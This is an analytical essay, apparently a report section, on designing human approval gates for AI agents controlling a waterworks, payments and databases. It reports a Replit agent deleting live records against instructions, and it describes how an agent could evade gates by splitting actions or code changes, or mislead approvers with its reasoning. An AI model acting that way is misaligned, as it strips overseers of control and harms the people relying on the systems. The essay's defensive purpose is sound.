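Approvers can keep a queue short without reviewing requests carefully. Each of the six approvers would handle 25 requests an hour, reaching 50 in two hours. Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands by their 50th request. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer received every request, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions went through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer received only the 64 per cent of requests that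 looked riskiest. Turan assumed the fatigue and used 125 deliberately hard cases, so the percentages don't predict real performance, but they show how extra requests can make a gate less safe.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The waterworks would hardly need a limit, because it would get perhaps three requests a night and its problem is reaching the engineer at all.

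### What remote operation saves

Owners who require local approval also lose some of the benefits they installed remote control for. The SANS Institute's *Remote Access Best Practices* points out that remote control saves flying a supplier's technician to the site and lets one technician look after several sites.

Wind farms benefit a great deal from remote support. Staff can address 60 to 70 per cent of faults remotely according to Prokon's *Remote monitoring & technical support for wind turbines*, and over 85 per cent according to Siemens Gamesa's *Remote Services for wind farms*. Both companies sell this service and may count faults differently. RES, a renewable energy company, says that a repair at sea that takes an afternoon can wait days for a vessel and suitable weather.

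In February 2022, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut the remote maintenance link to 5,800 Enercon turbines. They kept generating in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output. But if a turbine stopped with a fault, a service team had to reset it on site, according to an Enercon statement carried by the trade site Evwind. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that reconnecting more than 95 per cent of the turbines took until 19 April, almost eight weeks, partly because many wind farms had no backup link. A rule requiring local approval for every reset would have a similar effect permanently, and it would be tolerable only because a healthy turbine rarely needs a remote command.

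Electricity networks provide better figures on how much delay human approval adds. When a tree hits a power line, automatic switches can isolate the damaged section and supply the rest from a neighbouring line. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 such operations. Fully automatic switching usually took less than a minute, while switching that a control-room operator had to validate could take five minutes or more.

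| | Reduction in customers interrupted | Reduction in customer minutes without power |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 55% | 53% |
| Validated by an operator | 35% | 47% |

The first column exaggerates the difference, because the industry counts only interruptions of at least five minutes, and validation often pushes an outage past that limit. The second column is a fairer measure of what customers lost. The two methods were used by different utilities, so differences between their networks may have affected the results. Still, remote approval seems to have preserved most of the benefit. Local approval would not preserve most of it, because a crew sent to find a fault and restore power needs 20 minutes to several hours, according to the trade association NEMA.

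Small water utilities have few staff and long distances to cover. *SCADA Utility Solutions*, a supplier's case study, describes one with about 4,800 water customers whose farthest tank is more than 45 minutes' drive from the office. One local approval a day at that tank would take over 500 hours of driving a year, about a quarter of a full-time job. *Smart Monitoring Brings Peace of Mind to Rural Water Operations*, from Mission Communications, reports that the only operator of a Kansas water district used to drive more than 40 miles of gravel roads to read meters by hand.

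Remote control can also let small systems share qualified staff. West Virginia University describes one operator running several treatment systems from a central computer and visiting only those with problems. According to EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, a federal loan programme supported 179 projects with telemetry, remote metering or similar technology between 2013 and 2023, almost half of them in communities of up to 10,000 people. Communities of this size would have the most difficulty finding staff to meet a rule requiring someone on site.

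### Responses that cannot wait

A short circuit can destroy equipment or start a fire in less than a second. A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a breaker to open when they cross a preset threshold, often within a few hundredths of a second. That is too fast for a person to approve, so the human decision has to come earlier, when engineers choose the threshold. Some schemes for restoring power work the same way, and PAC World's *Protection Virtual Protection Systems* describes one type that acts purely on local measurements. Physical or local authorization should be required for changes to these settings, not for each operation of the relay.

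Waiting for approval can also cause harm in cyber defence. In the Polish attack, security software stopped the wiper without human approval. If it had needed approval first, many of the files would have been gone before anyone replied.

In July 2025, an AI agent at the coding company Replit deleted 1,206 records from a live database in seconds, despite an instruction to change nothing. Okta treats this as evidence that human approval cannot keep up with agents. But if the deletion had required approval, the reviewer would have had plenty of time, since the records would have stayed in place until somebody answered. A response to a harmful action already under way, however, cannot wait.

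Automatic defence needs limits too, because disconnecting the wrong machine can stop a plant. At the waterworks, security software could safely cut the agent's connection without approval, since the PLC would keep dosing at its last set point. Disconnecting the PLC from the operator screen would leave staff unable to see the process, so that should need approval except in circumstances engineers have agreed in advance.

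### How a gate causes harm

If a sensor fails at the waterworks and the PLC needs a corrected program while the only person who may sign out the key is on a flight, the missing key blocks the repair as it would block an intruder. The same can happen if the engineer loses the approval phone or has no signal. These failures may well coincide with an emergency. The utilities in the Department of Energy's study found that their communication networks had to be more resilient than the power lines, because they needed them most when storms had damaged the grid. An approval channel that depends on the local mobile network can also fail in such an emergency.

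Software can also lose a request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the programs that run agents, notes that if such a program restarts while a request is open, it may record the request as cancelled and treat that as a refusal, even though the engineer may never have seen it. Four of the five programs tested had no time limit for an answer, so an unnoticed request could hold up the task indefinitely.

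The most lasting harm comes from workarounds. The SANS Institute describes a technician who attaches a mobile hotspot to a server to work on it from bed instead of crossing the camp in the middle of winter. Anyone who finds the hotspot can then use it to bypass the plant's defences at any time. Leaving controller keys in the PROGRAM position is the same kind of shortcut. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own standing permissions for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An authorization requirement that staff permanently disable protects less than a milder one they would have tolerated.

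### Stopping, and refusing, are not always safe

Some commands reduce danger, and requiring approval for them adds risk. If the pH reading suddenly jumps and the agent wants to stop the dosing pump, the utility should normally let it. The town would receive somewhat more acidic water for a few hours, which is much better than an overdose of sodium hydroxide. Restarting the pump could still require approval.

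This asymmetry doesn't hold where stopping is dangerous. If the pump were adding chlorine, stopping it could let germs through to the town. A sewage station overflows when its pumps stop, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. An attacker can also do harm using only commands that look protective. The intruders in Ukraine cut off customers' power by opening breakers, which is also how a relay makes a damaged line safe, and those in Poland switched controllers to STOP mode.

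Engineers therefore need to define the safe state for each process in advance. Where simply stopping is dangerous, the safe state may be a fixed program in the PLC that holds the last approved dose or switches to a standby pump. The agent could start this program without approval but could not change it. The utility should also limit how often the agent can start it, since an agent hijacked by a prompt injection could otherwise interrupt treatment every hour.

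Refusing a request after a time limit raises the same difficulty. *SARC* requires refusal if nobody can answer within an action's *reversibility window*, the time in which someone could undo it without mounting costs. Its example is a purchase order of at least €50,000, which the system refuses after 600 seconds without a decision. This is sensible for a purchase because the buyer can usually resubmit the order later. But refusing a dose change leaves the old dose running, and that dose may be hazardous if the source water has changed.

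The more useful limit for the waterworks is how long the water can safely stay as it is. If that is 40 minutes, the gateway might call a second engineer after 10 minutes and, after 30, have the PLC stop sending water to the town, which could draw on its storage tank instead. If the on-call engineer lives 45 minutes away, the rule cannot require her to be at the pump for this decision.

### Ways to shorten the wait

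The agent can often do other work while it waits. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* describes an agent that sends a request to a phone and carries on with other tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that put questions to one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent continues with the steps that don't depend on the answer and withdraws its question if it finds the answer itself.

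An approval can arrive after conditions at the plant have changed. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores the complete call so that its details cannot change during the wait, but a dose of 14 that was right at two o'clock may be wrong at seven. The request should therefore expire, and the gateway should check the current readings before it executes an approved change.

*Pre-approved limits* remove the wait for some actions. The engineer could allow any dose from 9 to 12 milligrams per litre, for at most ten changes, until Friday. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway offers such permissions for one tool and one session, with caps on the number of uses and the total amount. The user can let the amount or a short text vary within bounds, but never the recipient or account. *AuthGuard-R* would let a supervisor pre-approve a class of actions for a single mission, but only if they are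 low-risk.

Nobody looks at the individual changes made under such a permission. A false sensor reading could move the dose to 12 unnoticed, so the whole range has to be safe, not just the values the engineer expects.

The Massachusetts utility NSTAR used an approval gate to find out what it could safely pre-approve. It tested all 166 of its automatic restoration schemes in a mode where a computer proposed the switching sequence and an operator had to validate it, then moved them all to full automation in 2013. The waterworks could do the same with small dose changes, but it should restart the trial whenever the agent's model changes, because one model's good record is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

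*Timed maintenance windows* suit work that can wait. The SANS Institute advises owners to keep suppliers' connections off by default where possible and to enable them manually only when needed. An engineer can then authorize a whole afternoon's work with one trip or one decision. As with any open remote session, the engineer doesn't approve each command. An urgent repair may also have to wait for the next window.

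*Batching* collects requests and presents them together. Some of the agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* already process requests hourly or overnight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, cites a research system, IsolateGPT, that bundles related actions into one decision while keeping each action visible. Approvers give each item in a batch less attention, and they can more easily miss one bad change among 19 ordinary ones. Batching works best when the items are alike, the screen shows unusual values first, and the approver can refuse one item without refusing the rest.

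For emergencies, the owner can provide an *override*, which lets someone act immediately and account for it afterwards. In many hospitals, a doctor can open a restricted patient record in an emergency but has to give a reason that someone may later review. The waterworks could keep a second key in a sealed box at the plant. Breaking the seal would alert the manager, the key's permission would expire after an hour, and someone other than its user would review every change the next day.

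Review after an override comes too late to prevent harm, so the utility should allow an override only where delay is likely to be worse than a mistake. The override could allow a dose within the PLC's upper limit but not the removal of that limit. The agent must not be able to trigger the override or declare the emergency. An intruder might still fake an emergency, for example with a false acidity reading, so that a tired operator breaks the seal. The operator should therefore check the water with a handheld meter first. If the reviews show that staff break the seal every month, the ordinary gate is probably too slow for the work, and the utility should change it before staff start using the override routinely.

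## Matching the gate to the action

An approval gate is worth adding when it prevents more harm than it causes. For one kind of action, an owner can write this as a rule:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance that a proposed action is bad, *e* is the share of bad actions the gate stops, and *L* is the loss when a bad action goes ahead. The left side is therefore the average loss the gate prevents per request. On the right, *c* is the cost of the approver's time and *d* is the cost of delay, including the cost of good actions the approver refuses.

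### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the unusual dose changes that the waterworks' agent proposes is bad, and that a bad one costs $5 million. Without a gate, the average loss is $500 per request. The engineer could approve requests remotely on her phone, or drive to the pump and approve them there.

| | Remote approval | Site visit |
|---|---|---|
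| Share of bad actions stopped (*e*) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Loss prevented per request | $300 | $450 |
| Approver's time and delay (*c* + *d*) | $60 | $600 |
| Net benefit | $240 | –$150 |

Remote approval is clearly worthwhile. The site visit stops more bad actions but costs more than it saves.

Compared with having no gate, the visit pays for itself once *L* exceeds about $6.7 million, but remote approval is still the better choice at that point. The visit stops an extra 30 per cent of bad actions and costs $540 more than remote approval, so it becomes the better choice only when *L* exceeds $18 million. An owner who compares each gate only with having no gate will therefore sometimes buy one that is too expensive.

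The owner can also decide not to give the agent the authority to act at all. Even with remote approval, each request costs $260 on average: $60 for the gate and $200 for the bad actions it misses. If the agent's proposals save less than $260 per request on average compared with decisions by staff, who also make mistakes, the utility should leave the decision to staff.

### Where the rule is weak

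Nobody knows *p* well. If it were 1 in 100,000, remote approval would save only $30, less than its $60 cost. If it were 1 in 2,000, the site visit would be the best choice. After *n* requests with no bad ones, an owner can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 good requests in a row, or 27 years at three a night, and the utility would have replaced the model many times by then.

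Working backwards from the break-even point may be more useful. In the example, remote approval breaks even when *p* is 1 in 50,000, so the utility can ask whether it has good reason to think the agent is more reliable than that. If it doesn't, it should keep the gate.

*Catastrophic losses* are harder to judge by averages, which suit a company that takes the same risk thousands of times and can absorb each loss. A small utility may not survive a single $5 million loss, and people will disagree about what dollar value, if any, to put on a poisoned town. The utility could instead set a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster and buy the cheapest gate that meets it. If the agent proposes ten unusual changes a year, the yearly chance that a bad one goes ahead is about 1 in 1,000 without a gate, 1 in 2,500 with remote approval and 1 in 10,000 with site visits. A town that insists on 1 in 10,000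 would have to pay about $6,000 a year for the visits, even though they aren't justified under the rule.

Residents, who don't choose the gate, would also bear much of the loss. A utility that counts only its own losses will tend to choose a gate that is too weak, which is a reason for regulators to set a minimum.

Finally, the rule treats bad actions as random, but *attackers choose their moment*. They can wait for a storm, when the engineer already has many requests to deal with, or falsify a sensor reading so that a harmful dose looks right. They can also keep trying until a request gets through. The value of *e* for honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to its value against an attack, and the owner should estimate the two separately. For a properly locked key switch, for example, *e* is much higher against remote attackers than against mistakes.

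### Gates for the waterworks

The utility could apply this reasoning as follows. The dose limits are again invented.

| Action | Gate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors | None, with a one-way feed | Reading cannot change the equipment |
| Setting a dose from 9 to 12 milligrams per litre | Automatic check, with limits on the total change | Every dose in the range is safe |
| Setting a dose outside that range, up to the PLC's limit of 20 | Engineer approves the exact dose on her own device | A mistake could be serious, but the change may be urgent |
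| Changing PLC code | Engineer reviews the code and turns a key at the cabinet | Bad code persists and can remove other limits |
| Disabling a safety function | Agent has no such power; two people do it on site | It removes the protection against other mistakes |

For *a dose within the range*, suppose the worst outcome is $1,000 of complaints and wasted chemicals. With the same *p* and *e* as before, remote approval would prevent six cents of harm per request.

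The worked example involves *a dose outside the range*. Remote approval is usually the better choice here, but it is weakest when a false sensor reading makes a bad dose look sensible. The utility could therefore accept remote approval only when two acidity sensors agree, and send someone to the site when they don't. The PLC would run its fallback program until that person arrives.

*Changing PLC code* justifies a visit more easily, because the loss can be larger and most changes can wait. If the engineer loads ten changes in one monthly visit, the $600 visit costs $60 per change, not counting her review time.

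Staff sometimes have good reason to *disable a safety function*, for example to bypass a high-acidity or low-acidity cut-off while they calibrate its sensor. The agent could schedule this work, but letting it set the bypass itself has almost no benefit. Two people on site should set the bypass by hand for a limited time, and one of them should check the water with a meter until the bypass ends.

### Making the harm physically impossible

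The utility could also install a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. If the plant treats 2 million litres of water a day, a dose of 10 milligrams per litre uses 20 kilograms of sodium hydroxide. A pump that can deliver at most 40 kilograms a day cannot raise the dose above 20 milligrams per litre at that flow. A hundredfold increase in the setting, like the one at Oldsmar, would only make the pump run at full speed.

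The calculation depends on the flow. If water moves through the plant at a quarter of the daytime rate at night, the same pump could produce 80 milligrams per litre. The utility would need a second limit, such as a smaller pump for night use or a mechanical link between the chemical dose and the flow. Diluting the chemical has much the same effect as a smaller pump. The utility could also feed the pump from a small tank that staff refill by hand. A tank holding 25 kilograms would run out after 15 hours with the pump at full speed, which limits how long an overdose can last but not how strong it is.

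A physical limit reduces *L* in the rule, whatever causes the bad action, and adds nothing to the cost of each request. If the right pump reduced the worst loss from $5 million to $50,000, remote approval would prevent only $3 of harm per request, and the utility could drop that approval. The limit also keeps working if an intruder reaches the PLC through a forgotten modem.

The plant loses spare capacity with a small pump. If the source water became unusually acidic and needed 25 milligrams per litre, the pump could not supply that dose. The utility could keep a second pump that someone has to switch on by hand at the plant, so local authorization would be needed only in that rare case. A small pump also doesn't prevent harm from too little of the chemical, because the agent could still turn the pump off.

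### A large payment

Suppose a company's agent asks to pay $2 million to a supplier whose bank details have recently changed. The payment changes two banks' records, so there is no equipment where someone could approve it in person. Requiring the finance manager to approve it in the office would not help much, since the agent may control what her office computer shows.

An independent check on the facts serves the same purpose here as looking at the pump does at the waterworks. The manager can phone the supplier from anywhere, using the number in the original contract rather than the one on the new invoice. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such requests is fraudulent. Approval on her own device with *e* = 0.6 would prevent an average loss of $1,200 per request at a cost of $60. If the phone call raises *e* to 0.9 and the total cost to $100, it prevents another $600 in losses for an extra $40.

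Payments have an equivalent of the undersized pump. The agent could pay from an account that holds only $50,000 and is topped up by a person when necessary. A bank could also delay payments to new accounts by a day, so the company has time to cancel a fraudulent payment. Both measures reduce the loss without relying on the manager to notice anything.

The company should still require out-of-band approval for the $2 million payment, with a trusted display of the amount and the account. A second approver would help if that person checked the order and the delivery instead of reading the same request.

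### Deleting a production database

A cloud database may have copies in several data centres. Standing next to one of the servers wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to delete the records, so local authorization makes little sense here too. She needs an accurate description of what the command would do, such as how many customers' records it would remove and whether anything has used them recently.

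Making the deletion reversible would be better still. The database could hide the records for 30 days before erasing them, or the company could keep backups that the agent cannot alter. If staff can restore everything within an hour, the loss might fall from $5 million to $20,000. At *p* = 1 in 10,000, remote approval would then prevent $1.20 of harm per request, so the company could let many deletions proceed without approval.

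Deleting the backups then becomes the high-consequence action, and a physical gate is useful again. The company can keep one copy on a disk that someone connects by hand only to update it or restore from it. The agent cannot erase the disk while it is disconnected. The company also needs to keep several older copies, because the newest may already contain damage that nobody has noticed.

### What governments and developers recommend

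The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, from US, Australian and allied agencies, is the most cautious about giving AI direct control. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also worry that AI may respond too slowly for some equipment and that operators may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. Where AI is changing control logic, they recommend points where a person can intervene, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or another sensor's reading. They also want a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation.

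The agencies do not require the person to be on site or specify how approval should reach the equipment. Remote approval of a dose could therefore satisfy the guidance, which is voluntary anyway. It is less clear whether the agent should be free to choose a dose between 9 and 12. The agencies want to limit such control rather than ban it, but letting the agent choose respects their warning about language models and safety decisions only if engineers have already made the safety decision by setting the range. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, summarises another of its conditions as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). That condition supports withholding a power from the agent when no gate is good enough.

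Microsoft's approach concerns the model's own behaviour. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published on 14 September 2026, covers the company's MAI models. It aims to keep people in meaningful control of increasingly capable AI, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the clauses that matter most for approval:

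- A model must not resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs renewed authorization to continue past it.
- The model brings operations with lasting effects to people's attention before it runs them.
- Files, web pages and other AI systems have no authority over the model by default.
- The model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

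A model that followed these rules would make fewer bad requests, so the draft could reduce *p*. But the draft is not a gate, because it relies on the model to recognise the stopping condition and obey it, and a model diverted by a prompt injection might do neither. Telling people about a lasting operation is also a weaker safeguard than waiting for their approval. Hennis notes that Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft, plans a revised version late in the year, and presents the code as an aim, not a guarantee. The draft also does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a buyer needs to find out which model runs each product.

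Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and how people use it. Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action, and it does not require anyone to be on site.

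The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a passer-by's face to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, because a false match can have serious consequences for the person identified. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do particular harm in these areas.

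The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and the Act itself names the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The waterworks' agent would fall under Article 14 if its job were to protect the plant or the public, but perhaps not if it only adjusted the dose for efficiency. An agent that pays suppliers or deletes database records would usually fall outside Article 14, even if the possible loss were large.

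The duties for high-risk uses on that list were due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products. The oversight requirements did not change. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mostly give the EU more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, so she would probably not see a stricter approval rule as the solution.

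Other developers prefer to rely on automated policy where possible. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the company SuperAgentX AI propose a program that checks every agent action against written rules. For each request, it returns a decision and a list of obligations, such as logging the action or obtaining a person's approval. They argue that enforcement is inconsistent because companies now scatter such rules across many applications. They also argue that the rules should not depend on which model or agent program a company uses.

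Automated rules run in milliseconds and are not subject to fatigue, so *c* and *d* are close to zero and even a rule that stops few bad actions is worth having. Rules also reduce the benefit of adding human approval. If fixed rules stop 80 per cent of the bad actions in the worked example, remote approval of the remaining requests prevents $60 of harm instead of $300 and only breaks even. It may prevent less than that, because the bad actions that get past the rules are probably harder for a person to spot as well.

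But a rule works only if someone can write it in advance, as an engineer can for a safe range of doses. No engineer can write a short rule that separates good PLC programs from bad ones, or that recognises a supplier's fraudulent change of bank details. For those decisions, a person's judgement may be the only useful check, and the potential losses are large enough to justify it.

AWS combines both approaches. It would let agents read data freely, have one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and require stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The review of low-risk changes looks too cautious. At the invented error rate used here, a change that could cost $1,000 does not justify even a minute of a reviewer's time, and AWS warns that too many requests lead to careless approval. One-minute reviews would be easier to defend if one in a hundred of an agent's requests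 were bad.

AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action. That can help with honest requests, but the agent's account can mislead an approver, as in Kodathala and colleagues' simulations. The waterworks could show the engineer the proposed dose and the sensor readings first, and reveal the agent's reasoning only after she has entered a provisional decision.

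### Splitting one action into many

An agent can get around a gate based on size by splitting a large action into small ones. At the waterworks, nine successive increases of 9 per cent would more than double the dose without any of them reaching a 10 per cent threshold for approval.

A *cumulative limit* counts the actions together. For a dose, the gateway should measure each change from the last dose a person approved, not from the current one. The agent could then raise the dose from 10 milligrams per litre to 10.9, but the next 9 per cent step, to about 11.9, would need approval. The fixed range of 9 to 12 works similarly because its ends do not move with the dose. The gateway also needs to limit the number of changes so the agent cannot keep switching between the two ends.

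For payments, the limit should apply to the account the money comes from. If each agent session may spend $200, twenty sessions can spend $4,000. A limit for each payee has the same weakness, since a thief can open several accounts. Only the bank, or a gateway that handles every payment, can track the total across all agents and payees.

The period a spending limit covers also matters. If a daily limit of $1,000 resets at midnight, an agent can spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this. The agent could still spend $1,000 every day, or $365,000 in a year, so the company also needs a monthly limit below the roughly $30,000 that the daily limit allows, and someone to review the payments. AWS suggests basing the level of approval partly on how frequent requests are, which would catch a sudden burst but could miss a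 series spread over a longer time.

The company should assume that a hijacked agent will use all of any limit, and so set each limit by the loss it could accept rather than by how likely any one payment is to be fraudulent. A low limit will sometimes block legitimate work, and a hijacked agent could use up the limit on purpose to stop urgent payments. An alert at half the limit would give staff time to find out why spending was high, and the approver could still authorize an urgent payment above the limit.

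Cumulative limits work only where harm adds up in something the gateway can count, such as money, milligrams or deleted records. They don't work for code, where changes that each look harmless can be dangerous together. One change might move the dose limit into a settings file, and another, a week later, might let the agent edit that file. Counting changed lines would not reveal the problem, so the engineer has to compare the whole program she is about to load with the version she last approved, and check what the agent could do with the new one.
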